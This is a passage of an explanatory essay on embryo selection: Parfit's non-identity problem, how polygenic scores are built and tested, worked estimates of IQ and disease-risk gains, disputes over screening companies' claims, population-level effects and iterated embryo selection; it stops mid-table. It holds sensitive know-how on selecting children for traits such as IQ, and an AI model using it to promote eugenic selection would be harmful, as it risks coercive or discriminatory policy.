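# Selecting Future People: Embryo Screening, Eugenic Policy and AI Influence on Who Is Born

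## What does it mean to change who is born?

Selection among possible people determines which person comes to exist. Medicine and schooling, by contrast, change someone who already exists or who will exist regardless. A couple make such a selection when they pick one embryo out of five or put off having a child for a year. Governments do so on a larger scale when they encourage some people to have children and discourage others. If enough of these choices favor the same traits, a later population can be taller or healthier than it would otherwise have been, even though selection has made no individual taller or healthier.

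The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the moral puzzle of changing who is born central to modern ethics. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked what could be wrong with an act that creates a worse-off population if no one in it would otherwise have existed. At the time, the practical examples were mostly about teenage pregnancy and energy policy, but parents can now pay a company to rank their embryos.

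### One egg, one sperm

Any cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) that yields several good embryos already involves a decision about who will be born, or at least who will be born first. *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a patient guide from Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, describes the steps. A woman usually takes hormones so that her ovaries produce several eggs at once. The clinic collects the eggs and mixes them with sperm in a laboratory. After the embryos have developed for two to six days, an embryologist picks the strongest and the clinic transfers it to the womb. Staff normally freeze any other good embryos instead of transferring them too, because transferring two raises the chance of twins or triplets, which carries health risks.

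The embryos in one dish are siblings. Each egg carries a new mixture of half the mother's genes, and each sperm a new mixture of half the father's. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* points out that probably no two eggs or sperm from one person have ever been genetically identical. To help parents compare their embryos, companies read DNA from cells of each one and compute polygenic scores, which are weighted counts of many genetic variants that predict a trait or the risk of a disease. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (May 2026), Orchid Health estimates only health risks, Herasight adds height and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics also adds eye colour and left-handedness. The service can cost up to $50,000, not including IVF. The companies say they have screened thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, but the American College of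 Medical Genetics and Genomics considers the science too immature for reliable estimates.

Suppose a couple had chosen the other embryo. Would their child have been the same person with different genes, or somebody else? Most philosophers who discuss the matter answer that it would have been somebody else. The American philosopher Saul Kripke asked how a woman who came from a totally different sperm and egg could have been Queen Elizabeth. Parfit gave the name Origin View to the general claim: each person grew from one particular pair of cells and could not have grown from any other. (Identical twins, who share a pair, force a small revision.)

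Philosophers have often defended the Origin View by arguing about tables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* recounts. A carpenter who built a table from one block of wood could also have built a second table from another block. The two would have been different tables, so the table from the second block could never have been the first one. But most people would allow that the first table could have contained one different molecule, and a long enough chain of such allowances ends in a table with no molecule in common with the original. *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* contains another objection. In one form of IVF, an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg with a syringe. The syringe is also part of the embryo's causal history, yet nobody thinks a different syringe would have made a different person. Defenders of the Origin View need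 to explain why the sperm matters to a person's identity and the syringe does not.

These objections matter little for embryo selection. A clinic could transfer two embryos from the same dish, and they would grow into siblings, who are two different people. Choosing one embryo over the other is therefore a choice between two people, whether or not the argument about tables is right.

The same thing happens unintentionally outside the clinic. Eggs and sperm do not live long, so a couple who conceive in June instead of April will almost certainly combine a different egg with a different sperm. Parfit claimed that anyone not conceived within a month of the time they actually were would in fact never have existed. He meant this as a fact about human reproduction, not a claim about what is strictly necessary, so most doubts about the Origin View do not affect it.

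Freezing an embryo is an exception. Battisti and O'Brien (2025), in *Exploring Repro‐Timing Harm and Benefit*, point out that a couple who freeze an embryo and transfer it years later will have the same child, but later. In 2022 a couple from Oregon had twins from embryos stored for about thirty years. The date of conception matters to identity only because a different date usually means a different egg and sperm.

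### Ruth and Clare

Parfit's last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), compares two imagined women. Ruth is pregnant. Unless she takes a painless treatment, the child she is carrying will have a disease that kills at the age of forty. With the treatment, the child will live to eighty. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease, who will live to eighty.

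If Ruth refuses the treatment, somebody loses forty years. That person could truthfully say that his mother had been able to give him a longer life and had not done so. Clare's child could not say this. If she had waited, he would not have lived to eighty. He would not have lived at all, and a different child would have had the eighty years. Provided that his forty years are worth living, it is hard to see how they could be worse for him than never existing. (The proviso matters: the argument does not cover a life so full of suffering that it would be bad for the person living it.)

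Clare could instead be in an IVF clinic, choosing between an embryo with the disease and one without. On the usual account of harm, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Battisti and O'Brien apply this account to embryos and conclude that a child from the affected embryo "has no complaint" against the parents, because that child could not have existed without the disease.

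Both situations now arise with one illness, spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Infants with its classic form usually die in their first year if untreated, the Oxford medical ethicist Wilkinson (2026) explains in *Parfitian Priority, Gene Therapy, and Disability*. In 2025 Finkel and colleagues described a mother who took the drug risdiplam from the thirty-second week of pregnancy because her fetus had the genes for this form. *Prenatal Management of Spinal Muscular Atrophy in the Era of Genetic Screening* reports that the child showed no clinical signs of the disease more than two years after birth. The review *State of the art* lists other problems the child has, including reduced vision, weakness on one side of the body and delayed development. The baby also took the drug from the eighth day of life, so nobody can tell how much the doses before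 birth achieved, but any benefit they had went to that same child.

Parents who carry the mutation could instead use IVF and transfer an embryo without the disease. Wilkinson notes that this would cost far less than gene therapy, which is about $2 million a treatment. Selecting an embryo would not benefit the child who would have had the illness, since a different child would be born.

This difference is easy to miss in ordinary speech. A friend may tell Clare that waiting would be better for her child. This is true in one sense, where "her child" means whoever turns out to be her child, much as "the tenant" can mean whoever rents the flat. Parfit compared this to a general who always makes his own side the winning side. The general may do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles takes military skill. Claims about populations are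 ambiguous in the same way. "The next generation will be healthier" can mean that doctors will have prevented illness in the people who are going to live, or that other, healthier people will live instead.

### The non-identity problem

Most people think Clare ought to wait before conceiving. Many also think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. These beliefs conflict if we leave aside effects on other people, because conceiving now would be bad for nobody. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying who is wronged by an act when the supposed victim would never have existed without it. Philosophers have proposed many responses, from denying that Clare does anything wrong to redefining harm.

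Parfit tested his intuitions by imagining a choice between two medical programmes, with money for only one. Two conditions in women, J and K, each cause the same disability in 1,000 newborn children a year. One programme would test pregnant women for J, which doctors can cure with a simple treatment. The other would test women for K before they conceive. K is untreatable but disappears within two months, so doctors could advise women who have it to wait. Either programme would cut the number of children born with the disability from 2,000 a year to 1,000. Cancelling the testing for J would leave 1,000 people a year with a disability that doctors could have prevented in them, whereas the 1,000 people affected by cancelling the testing for K would not otherwise have existed, because their mothers would have waited and conceived different children. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile.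 Others hold that benefits to particular people count for more.

The Zika epidemic of 2015–16 made this a practical question for health ministries. The virus is mild in adults but can damage the brain of a fetus. Mosquito control protects children who would be born anyway, whereas contraception lets women postpone pregnancy and so have different children. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, asked 763 people which they would fund. Most preferred mosquito control, but two thirds of those who did said that the identity of the children had played no part in their decision. Among those who preferred contraception, 95% said the same. The respondents were recruited through an advertisement on *Aeon* magazine's website, and half had graduate degrees, so they are a poor guide to the general public. Still, if educated people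 mostly disregard the problem just after reading an explanation of it, few voters or officials are likely to treat it as decisive.

The disagreement rests on two kinds of moral rule. One kind, a per-person constraint, forbids an act only if it wrongs, harms or intrudes on some particular person. Negligence law largely works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses "wrongful life" suits, in which a child with a genetic disorder sues the medical staff who failed to warn the parents of the risk. Most courts have rejected these claims because the child would very probably not exist without the mistake.

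An impersonal principle can rank one outcome above another even if neither is better or worse for any particular person. One such principle is Parfit's Q, which applies when the same number of people would live in either outcome. Under Q, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Clare therefore ought to wait under Q, whereas a per-person constraint permits her to conceive now as long as she wrongs nobody else.

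The gap between the two is wide enough to exploit. Wilkinson (2024), in *The Two-Tier Problem*, imagined a drug company that learns that one of its best-selling medicines causes rare birth defects. The company adds a harmless ingredient that alters the timing of ovulation. Any child with a defect is now a different child from the one the mother would have conceived without the medicine. The defects are as common as before, but no affected child is worse off than he or she would have been. Someone whose only concern was harm to those children would have to call this progress, and Wilkinson finds it hard to see any real improvement. (The company may well have wronged the mothers, but that is a separate charge.)

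Parfit's cases also differ in what the choice changes. The third woman, Sarah, can either have a child who will live to forty or have no child.

| What the choice changes | Example | Who is worse off if the woman chooses the shorter life? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Ruth treats the child she is carrying, or does not | Her child |
| Which person exists | Clare conceives now, or in two months | No one |
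| How many people exist | Sarah has a child, or has none | No one, if the child's life is worth living |

Real choices often mix these. A contraception campaign that leads some couples to wait will lead others to have fewer children. Editing an embryo's genes is even harder to classify. McMahan and Savulescu (2023) argue in *Reasons and Reproduction* that a small edit doesn't change which individual exists, so removing the gene for cystic fibrosis would be better for the person who grows from that embryo. The philosophers Douglas and Devolder, cited by Wilkinson, reply that without the option of editing, most couples with only an affected embryo would have tried another round of IVF, and that embryo would never have become a person.

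### Ways of changing who is born

Almost everything people do on a large scale changes who is born. Parfit asked how many people alive today would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Inventions like these alter whom people meet and when they conceive, and after a century or two everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. But there is usually no reason to expect the new children to be innately cleverer or healthier than the ones they replace. Choices shift a population's inherited traits only if they repeatedly favour one kind of child over another.

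Choosing embryos directly changes who is born, but only for couples who use IVF. Governments can affect many more births by preventing or encouraging them. Forced measures such as compulsory sterilisation plainly wrong people who already exist, and a per-person constraint forbids them whatever their effect on later generations. Gentler policies are harder to judge. Wilkinson describes a programme that would require women who take a medicine harmful to a fetus to use highly effective contraception. This would burden the women but would not harm the children they would otherwise have conceived.

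The lightest method is influence, which means changing whether, when, with whom or how people have children, without force. During the Zika epidemic, Public Health England advised people returning from affected areas such as Brazil to wait three months before trying for a child. McMahan and Savulescu describe one such couple, who could conceive Dom at once or Hannah three months later. Dom might have had serious cognitive impairments, so the advice in effect recommended having Hannah. McMahan and Savulescu think the couple had a strong moral reason to follow it, although never existing would not have been worse for Dom and, if born, he would have had a life worth living.

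Neither child would have had grounds to complain about the couple's decision, and the same would be true if the advice had been meant to produce taller or more obedient children. How far could such selection change a population, and why would it be wrong if none of the people selected has grounds to complain?

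## How much can one round of embryo screening change?

The effect of embryo screening on a population depends on how well polygenic scores predict a trait, how many embryos a couple can choose from, and what share of births involves such a choice. Geneticists can estimate the first two, and a short calculation combines them with the third. This calculation also accounts for most of the screening companies' headline numbers.

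### Building a polygenic score

A polygenic score starts with a genome-wide association study. Researchers collect DNA from a very large group of people whose height, test results or illnesses they know. They take one variant at a time (a place where people's DNA commonly differs) and estimate how much the trait changes, on average, with each extra copy of one version. A person carries zero, one or two copies, because we inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent. Most of the effects are tiny. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the example of height, where one copy of a variant adds between a tenth of a millimetre and one millimetre.

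The score is then a sum over all the variants:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that a person or embryo carries, and β is the estimated effect of one copy. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so statisticians adjust the weights to avoid counting the same signal several times. Some scores contain a few hundred variants, while the disease scores that the company Herasight describes in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* (2025) contain about 7.3 million. For type 2 diabetes, Herasight used data from about 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without it.

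The usual measure of accuracy is r², the share of the variation in a trait that a score explains among people whose data weren't used to build it. About 95% of men fall within a 12-inch range of heights. Herasight estimates that knowing a man's score would narrow that range to about 8 inches if the score had an r² of 0.50. Few scores come close to that r². Porneso puts the average for traits at about 0.10.

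A score also reflects the conditions in which the people in its data lived. Porneso imagines a score for educational achievement built from data on sixteenth-century women, which would be useless for predicting how girls do at school today. The actual gap is smaller, but companies still use data from living adults to make predictions about people who will reach middle age in the 2070s.

### Siblings and ancestry

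A company that ranks embryos has to tell siblings apart, which is harder than telling strangers apart because siblings differ less. According to *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank*, the scores of a couple's children centre on the midpoint between the parents' scores, with roughly half the variance of the general population.

The other difficulty is that a score can predict well among strangers for reasons that have nothing to do with the child's own genes. A variant that is common in a region with good schools will predict exam results in a national sample even if it has no effect on the brain. If parents with a certain variant read to their children more, the variant will seem to improve the children's reading directly, because children often inherit it. Two embryos from one couple would grow up in the same region with the same parents, so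 neither association helps to choose between them. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* contrasts these stable family advantages with the differences between siblings, which come almost entirely from chance in the making of eggs and sperm. The accuracy that remains when a score is tested among siblings is the direct genetic effect.

How much of a score's predictive power remains within families depends on the trait. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, the loss mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits and is much smaller for disease. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* points out that scores for cognitive and educational traits predict best among behavioural scores, and that these traits also show the strongest family-level effects. So the most controversial scores most need testing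 on siblings. Researchers do this by checking how closely the difference in scores between pairs of adult siblings follows the difference in the trait.

Accuracy also falls as ancestry diverges from that of the original study population, which is usually European. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does, and that link may hold in one population and not in another. Scott Alexander's comparison of screening companies, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), includes Herasight's estimate that a European couple with five embryos and no family history could cut their child's risk of type 2 diabetes by 47%, and an African couple by 29%.

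### The best of five embryos

The expected gain from choosing the top embryo follows from the facts about siblings. If the trait is measured in standard deviations (SD) and the score explains a share r² of its variance through direct effects, then the score contributes a variance of r² to the trait.

An embryo's score is the midpoint of its parents' scores plus a random deviation that depends on which genes the egg and sperm carry. If the parents' scores are independent, averaging them halves the variance, so the midpoint has a variance of r²/2. The random deviation accounts for the other r²/2, so its standard deviation is r/√2.

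All the embryos share the same midpoint, so ranking them means ranking only the deviations. Choosing the top embryo is like drawing n numbers from a bell curve and keeping the largest. If E(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, then:

expected gain = E(n) × r/√2

A score that explains 10% of the variance in a trait has a correlation of r = 0.316 with it. Scores vary less among siblings than in the general population, and dividing r by √2 to account for this gives 0.224. Among five embryos, the highest score is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations (SD) above the sibling average. Picking that embryo therefore gives an expected gain of 1.16 × 0.224 = 0.26 SD, or about 3.9 points on an IQ scale. With ten embryos, 1.16 becomes 1.54 and the gain rises to 5.2 points.

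| Variance explained by direct effects | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 IQ points | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

Screening ten embryos instead of five increases the gain by only a third. Halving the score's accuracy, measured by r², reduces the gain by less than a third, because the gain is proportional to the square root of r².

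These gains are averages over many families. The chosen children would still vary almost as much as everyone else, with a standard deviation of about 14.8 points instead of 15. For comparison, the geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that when one person takes an IQ test twice, thirty days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average. The 3.9-point gain is the difference between the child who is born and the average of the siblings who might have been born instead.

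Estimates of the IQ gain from screening have risen as the scores have become more accurate. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis on the website gwern.net, estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score of 2016. Gusev later calculated a gain of about 3.5 points for a score that explained 4.9% of the variance. He also argued that the gain from even a perfect score of this kind could not exceed about 6 points. He based this limit on a large sibling study, which found that common variants account for about 14% of the variation in IQ scores within families. Both companies that now sell IQ predictions claim a gain slightly above that limit for ten embryos.

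### Disease risk

A person either has a disease or does not, so the formula for the gain does not apply directly. Geneticists instead use the liability threshold model. In this model, everyone has an unobserved liability to the disease, which is the sum of the polygenic score, the genetic influences that the score misses and all non-genetic influences. Liability follows a bell curve across the population, and people above a threshold become ill. The threshold depends on how common the disease is. For a disease that affects 19.9% of people, it is 0.85 SD above the average.

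*PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for type 2 diabetes and a score that explains 21% of the variance in liability, both taken from Herasight's work. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowers the average liability by 0.38 SD. In the model, this leaves far fewer people above the threshold and gives a risk of about 10%, which agrees with the 47% reduction that Herasight reports.

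A cut from 19.9% to about 10% is a relative reduction of nearly half and an absolute reduction of nearly ten percentage points. When a disease is rare, the same relative reduction gives a much smaller absolute reduction. About 0.87% of people develop schizophrenia. If screening halved the risk for a couple with no family history, the absolute reduction would be less than half a percentage point, and about 230 couples would have to screen their embryos to avoid one case.

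The reduction in disease risk also depends on how couples use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) compared rejecting high-risk embryos with choosing the lowest-risk one in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. According to Gusev's summary of the research, rejecting only high-risk embryos cuts relative risk by less than 10% with current scores, whereas choosing the lowest-risk embryo can cut it by close to 50%.

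Gusev's deeper objection to the large percentages is that many people with a disease lie only just above the threshold, so a small shift in liability moves them below it. He simulated selection among ten embryos for body mass index, using a score that explains 9% of the variance, and found a reduction of about one point. If doctors call everyone above 40 obese, that one-point reduction cuts the rate of obesity by almost 45%, even though somebody with an index of 40 has nearly all the health problems of somebody with 41. The percentages mean most for diseases with a real biological threshold, such as cancer, where a person either has a spreading tumour or does not. For schizophrenia, Gusev cites evidence that severity runs along a continuum, in which case a small shift would make symptoms slightly milder and prevent few illnesses outright.

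### Embryos that fail

The calculations so far assume that any embryo could become a child, but many embryos with normal chromosomes fail to implant or end in miscarriage. If the top-ranked embryo fails, the clinic transfers the next one, and the advantage from selection shrinks.

Klausner and colleagues built this into PEStimate, a free online calculator that handles one disease at a time. Users enter the number of embryos, the chance that a transferred embryo leads to a birth, the prevalence of the disease and the accuracy of the score. They can also enter the parents' scores and the illnesses of close relatives. Klausner and colleagues proved that replacing the number of embryos with the average number of births overstates the relative risk reduction, because each additional embryo helps less than the one before. The error is substantial when a cycle yields up to about four or five potential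 births.

They give several worked cases:

- One parent has schizophrenia. The couple have four normal embryos on average, and half of transfers succeed. Screening lowers the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%.
- A couple already have a child with type 1 diabetes, and both parents have high scores for the disease. With five embryos and the same rate of success, the risk falls from 4.45% to 2.24%.
- A couple with enough embryos for two births want only to avoid the top 10% of genetic risk for coronary artery disease. The risk falls from 8.3% to 7.91%, so about 250 couples would have to do this to prevent one case.

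The diabetes couple halve their next child's risk, but they already have an affected child and high risk scores themselves, and the score for diabetes is unusually accurate. For parents with no family history, the starting prevalence is only 0.15%.

Failed transfers also make the benefits in the earlier examples much smaller. With five embryos and a 50% chance of birth from each transfer, the risk of type 2 diabetes falls to about 14% instead of 10%. With a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, the expected gain drops from 3.9 points to about 2.2.

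Couples often have fewer than five embryos to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a large fertility hospital in Changsha, China. Couples who had testing for chromosomal abnormalities averaged 1.7 transferable embryos per cycle, while those who had testing for an inherited single-gene disease averaged 3.1. The second group is unusually favourable for polygenic screening, yet only 55% of its cycles produced three or more transferable embryos.

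Wang and colleagues used this second group to see how a breast cancer score would work on real embryos. They first tested it on 184 sisters, 74 with breast cancer and 110 without. All the women had tested negative for the known high-risk mutations, and the unaffected sisters were older than the affected ones had been at diagnosis. The best of three scores used 263 variants and weights adapted to East Asian populations. It ranked a woman with cancer above a woman without it 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Women in the top 10% of scores had about four times the odds of breast cancer of the other women, but because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.7 to 9.6.

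The researchers then reconstructed the scores of 1,722 embryos from 310 cycles. Within a typical cycle, the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos were about 25 percentile points apart. Where that range fell depended on the parents' scores. When both parents scored in the top fifth, 71% of their embryos did too.

Finally, Wang and colleagues simulated choosing the embryo that looked healthiest under the microscope, as clinics normally do, and choosing the one with the lowest breast cancer score. After excluding embryos with the inherited disease, the embryo chosen by score was on average 12 percentile points lower on that score, or 10 points lower after also excluding embryos with abnormal chromosomes. In most cases the chosen embryo stayed in the same broad risk group. Wang and colleagues present the shift as a statistical result, with no evidence yet that it would prevent any cancers. The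 simulation is a useful check on the theory because it includes the small families and discarded embryos that simple models leave out.

### What the companies claim

Four American companies account for most of the public argument. Genomic Prediction, which now trades as LifeView, was the earliest. *Foretelling the Future* (Smolarczyk, Szeliga and colleagues, 2025) traces the first clinical use of polygenic embryo screening to the company's work on type 1 diabetes, reported in 2019. In 2025 Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 for five embryos and combined its disease scores into a single health score. Orchid sequences the embryo's whole genome, which can reveal new mutations that neither parent carries, and had scores for 12 diseases in 2025. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus says it screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases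 in addition to predicting traits. Herasight launched publicly in 2025 with 17 disease scores as well as trait predictions. It charged about $53,000 that year, while Nucleus charged about $9,000.

Much of the detailed criticism of the other three comes from Herasight, which competes with them. Alexander admits that his comparison has the same slant. Herasight asked him to write about its work, and he has used both Orchid's and Herasight's services on his own embryos.

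Herasight's complaint about Genomic Prediction has independent support. Genomic Prediction advertised on its website a 38% cut in the risk of type 2 diabetes from choosing among five embryos, but the calculation compared unrelated adults. Herasight recalculated it for siblings and got about 27%. Klausner and colleagues, who are academics, also conclude that the calculator overestimates the benefit because it compares unrelated people. Genomic Prediction told Alexander that its site clearly explains the method, and the site does say that reductions in IVF would be somewhat smaller.

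In *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, Genomic Prediction tested its health score by selecting among adult siblings as if they were embryos, using 21,539 pairs and 969 trios. Herasight points out that for 11 of the 20 diseases the reduction in risk was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not show that the scores fail for those diseases, because many of the error bars are wide enough to include both zero and the benefit found among strangers.

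Orchid's published accuracy for Alzheimer's disease included age as a predictor. Old people get Alzheimer's far more often than young people, so including age makes any predictor look better, but age cannot help anyone choose between embryos. By the end of July 2025, days after Herasight's criticism, Orchid had added a figure without age. Without age, Orchid's score ranked a person with the disease above a person without it 72.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the score from the study Orchid had compared itself with. In August Orchid defended its original figure, saying it had used the same measure as that study.

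Herasight criticized Nucleus most harshly. Nucleus's score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder reportedly used 12 variants and implied an accuracy of 3–6%, though the leading published score used 2.3 million variants and explained about 1%. Herasight based this criticism on Nucleus's reports for adult customers. Nucleus told Alexander that it had validated its models internally and would publish the results. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, an October 2025 preprint by Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, including Nucleus's founder, covers nine diseases.

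In September 2026 Nucleus released new models. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the IQ model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability among siblings, based on data from about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Nucleus advertised an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The gain over an average embryo is about half that, 7.2 points, which is close to what the formula above gives. Gusev had already objected to comparisons between the top and bottom embryos, because people who don't screen wouldn't deliberately choose the worst embryo.

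The same month, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found no adequate evidence that Nucleus could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. The finding is compatible with the 7.2-point estimate, because choosing embryos by score can raise average IQ across many families even if it often misses the embryo that would have the highest IQ.

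Herasight has published its own test of the cognitive score, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. The main sample was 4,642 sibling pairs from UK Biobank, a British health database, who had taken a short reasoning test. Among unrelated people, the score explained 16.4% of the variance in test results, and a difference of one SD in the score went with a difference of 0.406 SD in the result. Between siblings, the difference in the result was 0.355 SD, about seven eighths as large. Squaring 0.355 gives an r² of 12.6%, and the formula then gives 4.4 IQ points for the best of five embryos.

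Herasight advertised a gain of 5.9 points for five embryos in 2025, and a version of its calculator soon afterwards gave 5.3. Most of the difference from 4.4 comes from a correction for measurement error. A reasoning test that takes a few minutes measures ability imprecisely, which weakens the observed association between the genetic score and ability. After correcting for this in UK Biobank and in a smaller sample of American children, Herasight's researchers estimated a sibling effect of 0.448, which corresponds to 20% of the variance and a gain of 5.5 points. The correction is standard in psychology and reasonable here, but the result depends on how unreliable the short test is. The correction also explains how the estimate can exceed Gusev's ceiling of 14%, which applied to uncorrected test scores. Herasight's uncorrected estimate was 12.6%.

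The sibling design is the right one for embryo screening, but outsiders cannot fully check the result because Herasight keeps its scoring method secret. In the American sample, the correlation among African American children was 64% of the figure for children of European ancestry, which would cut the expected gain by about a third. Nobody has compared any company's predictions with the adult lives of children chosen this way, because the oldest are still in primary school.

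### Choosing for several traits

Most parents who screen would want a generally healthy child, and the gain on each trait shrinks when they select for many at once. Alexander estimates that choosing an embryo only to avoid breast cancer could reduce the risk of it by up to 46%, but choosing for overall health would reduce that risk by about 10%.

Selecting for a desirable trait can also raise the risk of an illness. Variants associated with more years of education are, on average, also associated with bipolar disorder. Gusev calculated that choosing the embryo with the highest education score out of ten could raise the risk of bipolar disorder about 1.4-fold. Alexander replies that nobody would be dismayed to learn that a naturally conceived daughter had come top of her class, even if this slightly raised her risk of some illness. Selection picks from the same natural range, he argues, so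 parents should be as pleased with the result. The comparison works if the benefit outweighs the added risk, which parents could judge only if the company had measured that risk. Herasight found that siblings with higher cognitive scores had a lower risk of several heart and metabolic diseases, which favours selecting for that trait. For most other combinations of traits, Gusev regards the side effects as unpredictable.

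### From one family to a population

If a share u of all births involves screening, and each screened birth brings an average gain G, the average of the whole generation shifts by:

mean shift = u × G

In the United States, IVF accounts for 2–3% of births, according to Alexander. If every couple using IVF chose the top of five embryos for IQ, using a polygenic score that explains 10% of the variance, their children would average about 3.9 IQ points higher than if the embryos had been chosen at random. At 2.5% of births, this would raise the national average by about 0.1 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. If half of all births involved the same choice, the average would rise by about 2 points.

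Small shifts in the average have larger effects at the extremes. Normally about 2,275 people in every 100,000 have an IQ above 130, which is 2 SD above the mean. Among children chosen as the highest-scoring of five embryos, the number would be about 3,880. The first row of the table allows for half of all transfers to fail. The last row assumes ten embryos that would all have led to births and a score as accurate as the companies now claim.

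| Screening | Gain per child | Shift at 2.5% uptake | Shift at 50% uptake | Above 130 per 100,000, at 2.5% | Above 130 per 100,000, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% score, five embryos, half of transfers fail | 2.2 points | 0.06 points | 1.1 points | 2,300 | 2,700 |
| 10% score, best of five | 3.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2,315 | 3,080 |
| 20% score, best of ten | 7.3 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 2,365 | 4,075 |

At present levels of IVF, screening adds only 90 people per 100,000 to the group with IQs above 130, even in the most optimistic row. At 50% uptake, it adds about 800 in the middle row, which enlarges the group by more than a third.

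For disease, the same multiplication applies to the absolute risk reduction. In the type 2 diabetes example with failed transfers, the risk falls from 19.9% to about 14%. Screening for diabetes in 2.5% of births would prevent about 14 cases per 10,000 people born. Screening in half of births would lower the national rate from 19.9% to about 17%. These figures assume that the couples resemble the general population and all choose embryos only on diabetes risk.

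Actual uptake is far lower than 2.5%, because only a small minority of IVF patients buy polygenic screening and they want different things from it. Screening is very unlikely to reach half of all births while it requires IVF. Alexander puts the cost at about $15,000 a cycle in the United States, a price that has barely fallen in twenty-five years. The woman also has to go through weeks of hormones and a minor operation to collect the eggs. Some governments could cover the cost (Israel already offers free IVF), but the physical burden would remain.

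Better scores would increase the gain, but only to about 9 IQ points from ten embryos in gwern.net's calculation, which assumed a score that captured everything common variants can predict. More embryos would help even less. By Gusev's calculation, selecting for education among ten embryos would add the equivalent of about ten months of schooling, and adding another ten months would take a thousand embryos. A much larger change within one family would require another method, such as repeating the selection over several laboratory generations before any child is born.

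## What could repeated selection in the laboratory do?

One round of embryo screening achieves little because the parents are choosing among siblings. Two people carry a limited set of variants, and ten embryos are only ten of the ways to combine them. Animal breeders get further by mating the best offspring of one family with the best of another, then repeating this with the next generation. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to do the same with human embryos, without waiting for them to be born and grow up.

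### Breeding from embryos

The proposal depends on in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), which means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from stem cells or other body cells. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes the procedure as Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2014. It has four steps:

1. Researchers compute a polygenic score for each of a set of embryos and keep the highest-scoring ones.
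2. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn the cells into eggs and sperm.
3. They fertilise eggs from one embryo's cells with sperm from another's, which produces a new set of embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the genetic change is large. Only then does a clinic transfer an embryo to a womb.

The embryos that supply the stem cells never become people, but their genes pass to the next set of embryos. Suppose the best embryo from each of two couples scores five points above its siblings' average. If researchers cross the two, the new embryos will average five points more than embryos from a cross between unselected siblings, and the next round of selection starts from that higher average.

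The idea came from livestock genetics. According to *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Chris Haley and Peter Visscher outlined the scheme in a 1998 paper. Shulman proposed it for humans in 2009 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New Paper* explains that the institute was interested because much cleverer people might be better at making AI safe. They might also build dangerous AI sooner, and MIRI could not tell which effect would be larger.

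The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow described the same process without knowing of Shulman's proposal. Sparrow (2013) called it "in vitro eugenics", which is also the paper's title, and compared it to the selective breeding of plants and animals.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimates

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) used a simulation of ten million couples to estimate gains in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points. The paper gives only upper limits for repeated selection, because Shulman and Bostrom expected each round to add less than the one before.

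Their simulation assumed that genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that the score detects all of these differences. In the formula for a single round, this is equivalent to a score that explains 50% of the variation in IQ. The table recalculates Shulman and Bostrom's rows with the 10% score from the earlier examples and with the 4.9% score from The Infinitesimal. The figures for repeated selection are the gain from one round multiplied by the number of rounds, so they are also upper limits.

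| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom | Score explaining 10% | Score explaining 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10, once | 11.5 points | 5.2 | 3.6 |
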